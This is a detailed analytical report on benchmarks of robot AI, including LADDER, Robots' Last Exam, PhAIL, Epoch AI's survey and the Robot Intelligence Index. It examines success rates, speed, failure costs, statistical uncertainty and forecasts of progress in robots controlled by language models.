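*LADDER* repeated part of the test on two physical arms, with 12 attempts at each task. The table combines all the tasks with more than one step.

| Robot | Steps | VLA alone | VLA with steps, checks and retries | PSP-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX | 2–3 | 1.2% | 31.0% | 76.2% |
| Franka | 2–5 | 5.6% | 58.3% | 75.0% |

The ranking is the same as in simulation, and on the WidowX the gaps are far too large to be chance. PSP-Agent had to estimate depth from ordinary images here, so its success did not depend on the simulator's exact measurements. On the Franka arm, wording again made a large difference. Told to move everything except certain objects, the VLA completed no steps in any of 12 attempts. Given the steps one at a time, with checks and retries, it completed 10 of 12 attempts.

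PSP-Agent's lead on the Franka arm is less certain. On the five-step task, the team allowed PSP-Agent nearly twice as many movements as the VLA. The team also ran PSP-Agent on this task twice without recording why. The table includes only the second run, which had 3 successes. All 12 attempts in the first run failed, and counting that run instead would lower PSP-Agent's overall success rate on the Franka to 66.7%. The physical tests did not include GPT-Policy, so Astra's 62.0% comes only from simulation.

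### Robots' Last Exam: whole jobs

Every step in LADDER is the same kind of action, whereas most jobs combine several kinds. To make a drink in a café, a robot has to find the right cup, operate a machine and serve the drink, and the cup's position affects every later step. Robots' Last Exam, whose first results appeared on 28 November 2026, tests 16 such workflows in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. Its developers chose the workflows using O*NET, the US government's database of occupations.

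The developers tested nine language models in two modes. In Agent Mode, a model controls free-floating grippers, with no arms attached, and a movable camera. In Embodied Mode, it controls a simulated Astribot S1, a two-armed robot with the usual limits on how its arms can move. The developers also split the work into 80 separate tasks, each starting from a correctly prepared scene.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the best results, completing 46 of the 80 separate tasks and 5 of the 16 workflows in Agent Mode. Claude Opus 5.5 completed two workflows and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one. In Embodied Mode, none of the nine models completed any workflows.

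Each separate task starts from a prepared scene, so earlier mistakes can't affect it. The drop from 46 of 80 tasks (57.5%) to 5 of 16 workflows (31%) therefore shows roughly how much worse Fable does when it has to work from the results of its own earlier steps. The totals suggest that each workflow consists of five of the separate tasks. If success at each step were independent of the others, Fable would complete only about 6% of workflows (0.575⁵), or one in 16. One likely reason it did better than this is that its successes cluster, as in the example of the bright and dim rooms. Some workflows may consist entirely of tasks it can do, while others contain one that it almost never can.

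The two modes use the same workflows but different bodies. A floating gripper can approach a cup from any side, but an arm may be unable to reach some sides, or its elbow may hit the shelf on the way, so the model has to find another approach. Fable's drop from five workflows to none suggests that these limits matter a great deal, although the movable camera in Agent Mode may also have helped by giving it a better view.

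With only 16 workflows, the success rates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Fable's 5 successes runs from 11% to 59%, and even a model with no successes could have a true rate of up to 21%. A score of zero also doesn't show whether a model failed at the last step or never picked up the cup. In LADDER, where evaluators recorded each step separately, Astra's most common failure was not reaching the object.

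## PhAIL and Epoch AI's survey: from a success rate to useful work

A warehouse manager who wants to buy a robot arm needs to know how many items it will move in an hour and how often someone will have to help it. A success rate gives neither number. A robot that puts a block in a bowl in 90% of trials might take five seconds or five minutes each time. After a failure, the block might be on the table, where the robot can try again, or under a shelf, where a person has to retrieve it.

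PhAIL, the Physical AI Leaderboard, measures speed and failures on a real robot. Positronic Robotics, which makes software for training and running robot models, launched it in March 2026. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that the company wanted measures closer to the ones businesses already use to judge automation.

### Moving spoons between totes

PhAIL's first task is a common warehouse job. An operator puts several items in a tote (an open box), and the robot has to move them one at a time into a second tote. The items are wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries. The robot is a Franka arm set up much like RoboArena's DROID platform. It gets 30 seconds per item, about ten times as long as a person needs by hand.

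A program picks the next policy at random and doesn't tell the operator which one it is. While the policy runs, the operator may intervene only to stop the robot if it does something unsafe. Positronic Robotics' *Introducing PhAIL* mentions robots that tried to put one tote inside the other or pushed totes off the table. The company publishes a video of every run, along with the robot's movements and the time of each successful placement, so outsiders can recount the results. A reviewer who knew which policy was running set these times by hand in about 40% of runs, but could not change the operator's count of successes.

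The table shows the first results. Completion is the share of items moved before time ran out.

| Controller | Items per hour | Completion | Minutes between failures or assists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by hand | 1,331 | 100% | |
| Person steering the robot | 330 | 100% | |
| π0.5 | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 |

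The best policy, π0.5, worked at 5% of the speed of a person using their hands. Much of that gap comes from the arm, the gripper and the controls, since a person steering the same robot lost three-quarters of their speed. π0.5 worked at 19% of the speed of a person steering the robot.

The last column matters just as much to a warehouse. One failure or assist every four minutes is 15 an hour, or about one for every four items. If each takes a minute of a worker's time, one worker can look after at most four robots. Those four would move 256 items an hour, a fifth of what the worker could move by hand.

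That calculation is rough because the interval between failures depends partly on PhAIL's time limit. A typical run has eight items and lasts at most four minutes. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) found that with a longer limit, the interval increases and the number of items per hour falls.

Small changes to the set-up also had large effects. When one tote hid the other from the external camera, GR00T's completion rate fell by 22 percentage points. That drop is far larger than the difference between GR00T and π0.5, so moving the camera between tests could easily reverse their ranking.

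### Who runs the test

Positronic designed the method, operates the robots and trained the four policies on about 13 hours of demonstrations. It used each developer's standard settings, so better tuning might raise the scores or change the policies' ranking. Positronic did not develop any of the four policies, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it sells into this market, and its partners in the project are Toloka, which supplies data, and Nebius, which supplies computing power. All three stand to gain if robot developers conclude that they need more data, computing and testing.

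One of the launch findings suits those interests. Positronic reports a correlation of 0.96 between the amount of training data for each object and the number of items per hour. Wooden spoons had 340 minutes of demonstrations and the best results, while batteries had 134 minutes and much worse results. But the correlation rests on only four data points, and batteries are small while spoons offer many places to grip, which could also explain the gap. Separating the two explanations would require training policies on different amounts of data for the same object. Outsiders can use the published recordings to check the scores, but not to determine what caused them.

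### The price of a failure

Arkhangelskiy combines speed and reliability in one curve. Let T be the time a policy needs to place one item. The curve is

F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

which is the share of items the policy has placed within *t* seconds. A fast policy's curve rises early. If the robot loses an item for good, for example by dropping it outside the workspace, PhAIL sets T to infinity. The curve of a policy that loses 10% of its items therefore levels off at 90%. If time simply runs out, PhAIL records only that T was longer than the time available.

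To get a single number from the curve, Arkhangelskiy calculates the average time per item, counting lost items and very slow ones as 240 seconds:

M = ∫₀²⁴⁰ (1 − F(t)) dt

The headline score is the ratio of M for a person steering the robot to M for the policy, averaged over the four objects. The person's M was 10.5 seconds, compared with 77.7 for π0.5 and 77.2 for GR00T, so the best policies were about seven times slower.

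Each failure in effect counts as 240 seconds, and changing that figure can change which robot wins. Suppose Robot A places 60% of its items in 10 seconds each and fails on the rest, while Robot B places every item but takes 60 seconds for each. If a failure counts as 240 seconds, A averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 240 = 102 seconds and B wins with 60. If a failure counted as only 100 seconds, A would average 46 seconds and win. A would also win on the share of items placed within 30 seconds, by 60% to zero.

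PhAIL's real data contain a similar reversal. GR00T placed the most items within 30 seconds (51%), ahead of π0.5 (47%) and ACT (44%). π0.5 had the highest headline score (13.8%), followed by GR00T (13.3%) and ACT (10.5%). ACT led on a third measure, with a 13.4% chance of placing an item faster than a person steering the robot does. ACT was often quick, but it did badly on the items it did not place quickly.

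Arkhangelskiy also tests whether two curves differ. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest vertical gap between them, and PhAIL averages this gap over the four objects. With 25 runs per object, the test reliably detected a difference between GR00T and ACT. Comparing success within 30 or 60 seconds did not reliably detect it even with 30 runs per object. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test therefore saves a lot of robot time, but it shows only that the two policies behave differently. Because their curves cross, a buyer still has to decide how much a failure costs before choosing between them. None of the tests could distinguish π0.5 from GR00T.

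### When the faster robot is worth less

By November 2026, PhAIL's leaderboard listed each system's reliability and its successful tasks per minute. If reliability is the share of attempts that succeed, a system with reliability *r* and *s* successes per hour makes *s* / *r* attempts. Its failures per hour are therefore

s × (1 − r) / r

| Controller | Reliability | Successes per minute | Successes per hour | Failures per hour |
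|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person steering the robot | 94.7% | 1.83 | 110 | 6 |
| Fastest policy | 71.2% | 3.08 | 185 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.1% | 0.45 | 27 | 15 |

In an hour, the fastest policy completes two-thirds more tasks than the person but fails twelve times as often. Suppose each success earns *v* and each failure costs *c*. An hour of the policy's work is then worth 185*v* − 75*c* and an hour of the person's is worth 110*v* − 6*c*, so the policy is worth more only if a failure costs less than about 1.1 times what a success earns. A battery that falls back into the tote wastes a few seconds, a loss that may be well below that limit. A broken bottle costs far more. If a failure costs more than 2.5 times what a success earns, the policy does more harm than good.

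Waiting time can also cancel the policy's advantage. If the robot has to stop after every failure until someone fixes the problem, a person steering the robot completes more tasks per hour than the policy once the average stop exceeds about 38 seconds. These calculations leave out wages. Including them would favour the policy, because steering a robot keeps a person busy all the time.

Astra has fewer failures per hour than the fastest policy only because it attempts so few tasks. It has more failures per success, and it completes 27 tasks an hour. Waiting for the model is a likely reason it is so slow. Laurente-Ticong reports that in Artificial Analysis's simulated humanoid test, the robot spent only a small fraction of each session moving.

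The tasks or the way of counting must have changed since March, so comparing this table with the March one doesn't show that robots have overtaken people in eight months. In March, a person steering the robot moved 330 items an hour, or 5.5 a minute, which is three times the November figure. Arkhangelskiy had planned to add insertion and the assembly of small parts, and Positronic Robotics' *Is Physical AI Ready?* says other robot bodies were to join from the second quarter of 2026.

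A person steering a robot is also easy to beat. In March, people were four times faster by hand than when steering a robot. If the same ratio held for the November tasks, a person working by hand would complete about seven a minute, more than twice as many as the fastest policy.

### Epoch AI's fourteen tasks

PhAIL gives detailed numbers for a narrow range of work. Epoch AI covered a wider range in its February 2026 survey of how close robots are to doing 14 jobs: five in industry, six in the home and three that mainly involve navigation. Epoch AI placed each job in one of five stages, based on the best available robot of any shape. At the *early research* stage, robots have shown only fragments of the job. At *significant limits in lab*, they have the individual skills, but under severe constraints. At *validated in lab*, they can do most of the job fairly reliably in controlled surroundings.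 A *pilot deployment* is real use in a limited area, and a *production deployment* is commercial use with proven economic value.

The table gives one example of each.

| Stage | Job | Reliability | Speed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Assemble IKEA furniture | No figure | No figure | None shown |
| Significant limits in lab | Insert a key or other small object | Often low or unclear | 3–5 times slower than a person | None shown |
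| Validated in lab | Fold basic laundry | 95% for T-shirts, 75% for jeans | Up to 20 times slower for an inside-out T-shirt | Some new clothes and homes |
| Pilot deployment | Deliver food | High, but some robots get stuck | About 7 km/h on wheels | Small areas of a few cities |
| Production deployment | Pick items in a warehouse | Over 99% | Close to human | Thousands of objects, one kind of site |

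A Berkeley robot had come closest to assembling furniture, by holding shelf planks in position while a person put in all the screws. The last plank had special handles so the robot could grip it. No robot had shown that it could use the tools or handle the different parts that the job requires.

Physical Intelligence's robot could put a key in a lock and turn it, but it was about five times slower than a person. Its reliability averaged around 52% across the company's set of challenge tasks, which included this one. It also turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the robot had learned those particular locks, much as the policies tested on LIBERO had learned where the salad dressing was.

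Laundry folding was further along. Several robots could do most of it, and Physical Intelligence's π0.6 had folded 50 new items in a home it had not seen before, but nobody was selling a robot that could fold a family's whole wash. Robot food delivery already had paying customers. Uber Eats had used wheeled robots in parts of Japan for nearly two years, although such robots sometimes stopped in the middle of the road.

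In warehouses, Amazon's Vulcan arm picks items as different as books and bags of sweets from storage shelves at close to human speed. It alerts a person when it can't handle something. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to move it into position and it costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000. Both robots repeat a simple action in surroundings that the owner controls.

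The evidence behind the stages varies in quality. The figure of over 99% for warehouses comes from interviews with roboticists. Epoch AI had no direct measurements for the robots that carry passengers or work underwater, so it inferred high reliability from companies' continued use of them. That is reasonable, since few customers would keep paying for a robot that constantly failed, though a company may keep an unreliable robot running with a lot of human help. But it would be circular to then use that inferred reliability to explain why companies deployed the robots.

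### Speed and cost

Epoch AI found that robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but did not see this as the main obstacle. A robot can work 20 hours a day. At a quarter of human speed, as in Figure's hour-long parcel-sorting demonstration, it would do about five hours of human work in that time. That is less than a full shift, so long hours make up for only part of the difference. Speed matters less at home, where the owner can leave the robot to fold the laundry and come back later.

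Epoch AI expects a large market for a household robot that could fold and clean with more than 90% reliability, even at about $20,000. A professional cleaner in the United States costs an average of $175 per visit, so someone who pays for a weekly visit would recover the price in a little over two years if the robot did everything the cleaner does. If the owner still had to call the cleaner every second week, the payback time would double.

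### Why navigation is ahead

All three of Epoch AI's navigation jobs had reached pilot or production deployment by February 2026. Of the eleven others, only warehouse picking had.

The main reason is that navigation tolerates larger errors. A robot crossing a room can be 10 cm off course without harm, but a gripper that is 10 cm off will miss a glass, and one that is 1 cm off may knock it over. A gripper also has to touch objects with the right force, whereas a moving robot tries to avoid contact. This makes navigation easier to simulate, because the simulator doesn't have to calculate friction between fingers and objects accurately. Developers can therefore do more of the training in software.

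Navigation robots can also specialise in one kind of terrain. A delivery robot needs only wheels and a submarine only propellers. A household robot, by contrast, has to handle wet plates, socks and bin bags with the same pair of hands. Still, many navigation deployments cover only mapped or restricted areas, and the best four-legged robots run for about two hours before they need charging.

### Transfer as the limit on use

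Transfer matters most where nobody can arrange the surroundings to suit the robot. A warehouse owner can keep the lighting and shelves the same and send unusual items to a person, but a home changes as the family buys new pans, moves the sofa or leaves the dishwasher half full. Epoch AI considers transfer the main obstacle for most uses, and notes that most demonstrations show robots trained for one job in one place.

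Some of the things that stop a robot are hard to predict. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a walking robot from Fauna Robotics that coped with almost every floor until a very rough carpet tripped it up, after which the company bought a lot of carpets. Fetch Robotics had tested its warehouse robots in a simulation in which workers always went to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't always do that, and the system performed very differently.

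Robots may also handle new homes more easily than new conditions. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on data from around 104 homes, and it then tidied unfamiliar bedrooms almost as well as a policy trained in those rooms, though it often needed more than one try. But nobody had tested whether the company's robots could handle dried food instead of fresh, or a nearly full dishwasher instead of an empty one. A robot that can work in an unfamiliar kitchen may still fail the first time it has to deal with stuck-on pasta sauce.

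PhAIL does not yet measure any of this, because all its objects appear in the training data. Its failure rates would probably be higher with unfamiliar objects.

Quick retraining could replace transfer where a job stays the same for months. The company mimic robotics, which derives robot movements from a video model, says its FLUX-mimic can learn some tasks from as little as 30 minutes of robot data, compared with 30 hours or more for earlier methods. Audi has tested it on soft parts that conventional robots can't handle. The claim comes from a press release without success rates, but if it holds, a factory could retrain its robots for each new part. A household would gain much less, because it would have to retrain its robot for each new item, such as a different duvet.

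### What the companies report

Companies have run robots for much longer, and in more places, than any public benchmark has. Their results show what robots can do over months of work, but the companies choose the conditions and publish the numbers themselves.

DYNA Robotics has the best evidence of steady work. Epoch AI reports that the company's DYNA-1 model folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, with a success rate of 99.4% and at about 60% of human speed. That is about five failures in a day and one napkin every 100 seconds, which implies that a person would need about a minute for each. That seems slow for a simple fold, so the comparison with human speed depends on how elaborate the fold was or how DYNA timed the person.

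In a separate deployment at a commercial laundry, DYNA's robot folded more than 200,000 towels in three months, and 99% of them passed a quality check. That 99% could include towels a worker had untangled for the robot, so it isn't a rate of success without help. Both jobs show that a learned policy can run all day on one narrow task. But they involve flat, uniform pieces of cloth, so they are weak evidence about how well a robot would fold shirts, jeans or a mixed basket.

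Figure, the humanoid maker, instead tested its robots in 30 homes that they had not trained in, and published the results in September 2026. The robots, which ran its Helix 2.5 model, had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, they finished the whole task in 56% of trials. A version of the model trained without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour did so in 9%.

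Figure kept the other training conditions the same, so the 47-point gain is good evidence that the dataset helps with transfer. The gain does not measure a year's progress, because the weaker version was not last year's model. The robots had also practised the same kinds of task elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. Market Business News mentions no human help during the trials. An owner would still find more than four in ten chores unfinished.

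In 2025, BMW ran a ten-month pilot in which an earlier Figure robot put sheet-metal parts in position for welding at the company's plant in South Carolina. BMW reports that the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours, or 72 an hour. That total doesn't show how many parts the robot dropped or how often a worker stepped in. The pace alone doesn't establish that the robot could work unattended, since PhAIL's π0.5 moved 64 items an hour in March and needed help about 15 times. BMW also added safety barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G coverage. The pilot therefore shows that a humanoid can do one repetitive job in a factory adapted to it, but it doesn't show whether the robot could safely work beside people.

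Human help is easy to overlook in such reports. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) says that when Tesla's humanoids served drinks at an event in 2024, people were almost certainly controlling them remotely. Loki Robotics, whose cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices, acknowledges that many unusual situations required remote control. The company 1X advertises its NEO home robot for $20,000 and plans to let owners book a remote expert for difficult chores. Such help can make a robot useful sooner, but the price has to cover the expert's time, and a stranger may see inside the home.

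Demonstrations and tests are also short compared with real work. The most impressive demonstrations cover tasks that take a person a few minutes, while a worker may spend hours on an engine or a set of cabinets. Some faults appear only as a robot ages, so a test of 70 trials on a new robot would not reveal them. Understanding Robots reports that some of Agility Robotics' older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually flexed out of position.

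### What has changed since February 2026

In February, Epoch AI had seen no sign that Figure's robots could tidy in unfamiliar places, but Figure has since reported results from trials in 30 homes. Tidying still belongs at "validated in lab", because the 56% success rate comes from the company's own trials rather than from a deployment. If 1X delivers NEO to customers as planned and the robots do their chores mostly without remote help, some household jobs could move up to the pilot stage.

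The stage assigned to laundry depends on which items the job includes. DYNA's commercial work with towels and napkins already met the definition of a pilot in February, but Epoch AI kept laundry as a whole one stage lower because its definition of the job also includes T-shirts, trousers, sweaters and sheets. Someone who runs a hotel laundry could reasonably place their own job a stage higher. Audi's tests with soft parts might eventually justify a similar move for a factory job, but without success rates they don't justify one for cable insertion or precision work.

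The survey's expectations for general language models are the most out of date. Epoch AI expected models such as Gemini 3 Pro to help robots understand a request, decide where things belong and keep track of a plan, while specialised policies made the movements. By November, GPT-6 Astra was on PhAIL's leaderboard with a reliability of 64.1%, only seven percentage points below that of the fastest policy. However, it completed just 27 tasks successfully an hour, which was far too slow for most warehouse work.

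## The Robot Intelligence Index: how fast robots are improving

Few robot benchmarks last long enough to show a trend. LIBERO is saturated, Robocurve has retired RoboDojo-RC, and PhAIL's results from March and November 2026 are not comparable. The Robot Intelligence Index is an attempt to measure progress despite this by linking many benchmarks into one rating. Playground, a company that ranks robot policies and offers to evaluate them for developers, uses the index in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) to argue that progress sped up sharply in the autumn of 2026.

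### One rating from many benchmarks

Averaging raw scores from different benchmarks would make little sense, because the same policy, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeds in 97.1% of trials on LIBERO and 0.02% on RoboDojo. The index instead concerns which of two policies scores higher on the same benchmark. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two ratings gives the odds:

odds that A outscores B = 10^((A's rating − B's rating) / 400)

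A 400-point lead therefore means odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance of outscoring the rival. The odds are even when scores are equal and roughly double with every 120 points of lead.

The best policy in the index in October 2024 was π0, with a rating of about 1250. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, has a rating of 2051. The difference of 801 points corresponds to odds of about 100 to 1, calculated as 10^(801/400). Playground gives the odds as 104 to 1, or 6.7 doublings in 25 months.

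The odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, as in RoboArena's ranking. The leader in early November had odds of about 20 to 1 of beating π0, and GPT-6.2 Astra has odds of about 5 to 1 of beating that leader, so Astra's odds of beating π0 are about 100 to 1.

The multiplication works only if one number describes each policy well. Suppose the older leader beat π0 mostly on tasks with precise movements, and Astra beat the older leader mostly on tasks that require reasoning. Astra's odds against π0 on precise tasks could then be much worse than 100 to 1. This is a real concern for robots, because rankings of the same models on different robot bodies had an agreement of only 0.24 in RoboColosseum.

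### What Playground reports

Over two years, the leading policy's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months, but since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks. Most of the recent rise came from language models that control robots by writing code. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are now the top two policies, and nine of the top ten are less than three months old. Policies built specifically for robots have also improved, but Playground finds that they are still improving at the slower two-year rate.

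A second claim is that robots can do a growing share of tasks fairly reliably. On five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, the best policy completed 17% of tasks at least 80% of the time in August 2025. The share rose to 25% a year later and to 43% by November 2026.

These shares are easier to interpret than ratings because they count tasks that robots finish. But with few trials, it is hard to tell whether a policy meets an 80% threshold. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that even 63 successes in 70 trials are barely enough to show that a policy clears it. With ten trials, a policy whose true success rate is 70% has a 38% chance of succeeding at least eight times. If an evaluator tests five such policies and counts only the best result, that result has a 91% chance of reaching 80%.

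The share can therefore rise just because more policies enter. But this kind of luck would also have inflated the earlier figures, so it probably doesn't explain the whole jump from 25% to 43%.

Playground also found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, and then a 21-fold rise in the leader's odds in three months. This rise matters if it holds up, because precise movement was GPT-6 Astra's main weakness on RoboDojo in September. But RoboDojo's best policy in July completed only 12.0% of the precision trials, so a new leader could easily outscore its rivals and still fail most of the time.

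### Nine times in three months

Playground also states that relative capabilities rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the preceding year. This seems to conflict with a doubling every five weeks, which would multiply the odds by only about six in three months (13 weeks, or 2.6 doublings). A ninefold rise in that time requires a doubling about every four weeks.

Both figures come from the same ratings. The ninefold rise compares the leader in late August with the leader in late November. The five-week figure is the slope of a smooth curve fitted to the ratings since 1 September, and a fitted curve doesn't have to pass through the first and last points.

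The rise was much less smooth than you would expect from either number. The table splits the period into four parts. Its odds and doubling times are approximate and are calculated from the increases Playground reports.

| Period | Leader's odds against π0 | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to August 2025 | from 1 to 5 | 4–5 months |
| August 2025 to August 2026 | from 5 to 11 | 9–10 months |
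| Late August to early November 2026 | from 11 to 21 | 3 months |
| Eight days in November 2026 | from 21 to 104 | 3–4 days |

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 points in those eight days, almost three-quarters of the gain over the three months. The estimate that robots' odds double every five weeks depends heavily on these two releases. An analyst using the same ratings in early November would have found a doubling time of about three months.

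The next few months could change the figure just as much. If no policy overtakes GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of February 2027, the average doubling time since August will exceed eight weeks.

The new ratings are also based on little testing. GPT-6.2 Astra had been available for six days when Playground published its analysis, and GPT-6.2 Sol's rating came from only one robot benchmark. Results on other benchmarks could change either model's rating considerably.

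### Better models or better control software

Some of the rise may come from better harnesses rather than better models, as in Robocurve's bottle experiment. NVIDIA saw a smaller difference between two ways of running GPT-6 Astra on RoboLab. The model completed 74.8% of trials when it worked in a continuous Codex session and 66.3% when it gave movement commands directly, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026).

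The humanoid test from Artificial Analysis helps separate the two explanations, because every model used the same simulated robot and control software. The test came out two days after Playground's analysis, so its results could not have influenced the index. The table shows the scores that Laurente-Ticong lists for older and newer versions of three models.

| Model family | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
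|---|---|---|---|
| Astra (GPT-6 to GPT-6.2) | 46.1 | 71.0 | 24.9 |
| Claude Fable (5.1 to 5.2) | 29.1 | 57.5 | 28.4 |
| Sol (GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2) | 33.1 | 53.7 | 20.6 |

All three gained at least 20 points, which is good evidence that the models themselves improved in the autumn. The scores include partial credit and come from ten tasks in one simulator, so they don't show how much better the models would be with a real robot.

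### Robot skill and coding skill

If language models control robots by writing code, models that are better at coding should be better at controlling robots. Playground compared 21 language models and found a rank correlation of 0.81 between their robot ratings and their average standing on 13 coding benchmarks. It then fitted a trend line to the 13 models released before October 2026 and checked whether the newer ones fell on it.

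GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating was 382 points higher than its coding results predicted, which corresponds to odds of nine to one. Claude Fable 5.2's rating was 190 points higher than predicted, and Gemini 4 Carbon's was close to the prediction. Gemini 4 Carbon's average coding percentile was 84, up from 64 for Gemini 4 Argon, but its robot rating was only 70 points higher. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding percentile rose less, from 79 to 86, but the robot rating rose by 317 points.

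Playground believes that AI companies have begun training their models specifically for robots. This is plausible, since unwire.hk reports that OpenAI moved its robotics researchers into its main research team after finding that general models could control robots directly. But Playground acknowledges that no one can identify the cause from public results.

The gap may instead arise because the coding percentiles understate how much the models improved. A percentile cannot exceed 100, so a model already near the top can become much better at coding and gain only a few points. To test for broader improvement, Playground also accounted for a general intelligence index, and GPT-6.2 Astra was still 362 points above the trend. General ability is therefore less likely to explain the gap, though the general index may have a similar limit at the top.

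The cause of the November jump matters for forecasts. If companies have only just started training models on robot tasks, the first attempt may have brought easy gains that they can't repeat. It could also be the start of a larger effort, with more robot data and further large gains.

### Outscoring a rival and finishing the task

As with RoboArena's ratings, a policy can have high odds of outscoring a rival even if its success rate is low. Suppose two policies have true success rates of 12% and 8%. In a benchmark with 100 trials each, the better policy has odds of between five and six to one of getting the higher score. With 1,000 trials each, its odds rise to several hundred to one, although neither policy has changed and the better one still fails 88% of the time.

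The index's baseline, π0, is also weak. It succeeds in 5.0% of trials overall on NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard, and in 6.4%, 1.9% and 0.5% of trials in three groups of tasks, so a policy could beat it on almost every benchmark without being useful.

RoboLab provides a better check on absolute progress because its tasks stay the same for every policy. One measure of progress is the odds of success, which is the success rate divided by the failure rate. π0's success rate of 5.0% gives odds of about 0.05. GPT-6 Astra's 74.8% gives odds of about 3, which is 56 times as high, or 5.8 doublings. The two models came out about 23 months apart, so the odds of finishing a RoboLab task doubled about every four months. Using the 66.3% that Astra achieved by direct control, the doubling time is a little over four months.

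The best policy built for robots had reached 51.0% by November 2026. Its odds of success are about 20 times π0's, which gives a doubling time of nearly six months. These calculations agree fairly well with Playground's two-year rate, although they measure something different. They also cover only one simulator, and developers may have tuned the newer systems to its tasks.

The cost per successful task also varied widely. unwire.hk reports that Astra's continuous Codex session used 30.9 million tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, and cost about $36.40 per successful task. Direct control cost $1.96, but responses took about 18.6 seconds on average.

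### From one task in ten to nine in ten

The best language model finishes one in ten attempts at the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, Robocurve's physical test. Each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of model use, including the failed attempts. Playground projects that if the pace since September continues for a year, the best system will finish about nine in ten, taking about 3 minutes and $12 each. At the slower two-year pace, it would finish about a quarter.

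The fall in time and cost follows from the higher success rate. If one attempt in ten succeeds and each success costs $115, an attempt costs $11.50. If nine in ten succeed and the price of an attempt stays the same, each success costs $11.50/0.9, or about $12.80. By the same calculation, the time per success falls from 30 minutes to a little over 3.

This may be too cautious, because models and harnesses could become cheaper and faster. But higher success rates sometimes require more expensive attempts. On RoboLab, Astra's Codex session raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points over direct control but cost about 20 times as much per attempt.

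The projected success rate is much less certain. Going from 10% to 90% in a year raises the odds of success from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase. That takes 6.3 doublings, or one every eight weeks. Going from 10% to 25% triples the odds, which means doubling them about every seven and a half months. Both rates are slower than the corresponding rates for outscoring rivals, so the projection seems to account for the difference between the two kinds of odds. If the odds of success themselves doubled every five weeks, the robot would finish more than 99% of tasks after a year.

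The table shows how much the forecast depends on the assumed pace. Each row starts from a success rate of 10%.

| Odds of success double every | Success rate after one year |
|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 91% |
| 3 months | 64% |
| 5 months | 37% |
| 10 months | 20% |

All four are plausible because the index's pace has varied so much since 2024. A buyer who needs 90% reliability should therefore not plan on having it within a year.

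The starting success rate of 10% is uncertain too. If it came from 2 successes in 20 trials, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 32%. An 81-fold rise in the odds would then lead to a success rate between about 50% and 97%.

The calculation also treats all the hardest tasks as one group that improves steadily, but progress may be uneven. A robot may fail at one task because the language model chooses a poor plan and at another because the gripper can't hold the object. A better language model could solve the first task within months and leave the success rate on the second at zero. Since Robocurve has retired RoboDojo-RC, the forecast may never be tested on the tasks it concerns.

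### METR's time horizons and self-driving cars

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a different yardstick. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human professional takes, that the model completes half the time. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied this measure to several kinds of work. The formula is roughly

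P(success) = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

where *h* is the model's time horizon, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, σ is the logistic function, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 0.6, the average in METR's software tests, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

METR found that horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

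The calculation for driving uses the average time between *disengagements*, when the driver has to take over or the system switches off. If these happen at a constant rate and the average gap is *m* minutes, the chance of driving for *t* minutes without one is exp(−t/m). The time horizon is the driving time at which this chance is one-half, which is *m* × ln 2. An average gap of 60 minutes means a horizon of about 42 minutes.

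The 20-month figure is a rough estimate for Tesla's cars only. The data came from Tesla owners, through surveys and phone apps, and the results may look too good if owners used the system mainly on roads where they expected it to work. METR also thought that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo does not publish the numbers needed for the calculation.

Time between failures is still closer to what a robot's owner needs to know than the odds of outscoring π0. In PhAIL's March results, π0.5 went about four minutes between failures or assists. To average one interruption per eight-hour shift, a robot would have to go 120 times as long, which takes almost seven doublings. That would take eleven and a half years if the interval doubled every 20 months, almost three years if it doubled every five months, and eight months if it doubled every five weeks. Only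 the 20-month rate describes time between failures, and it comes from cars.

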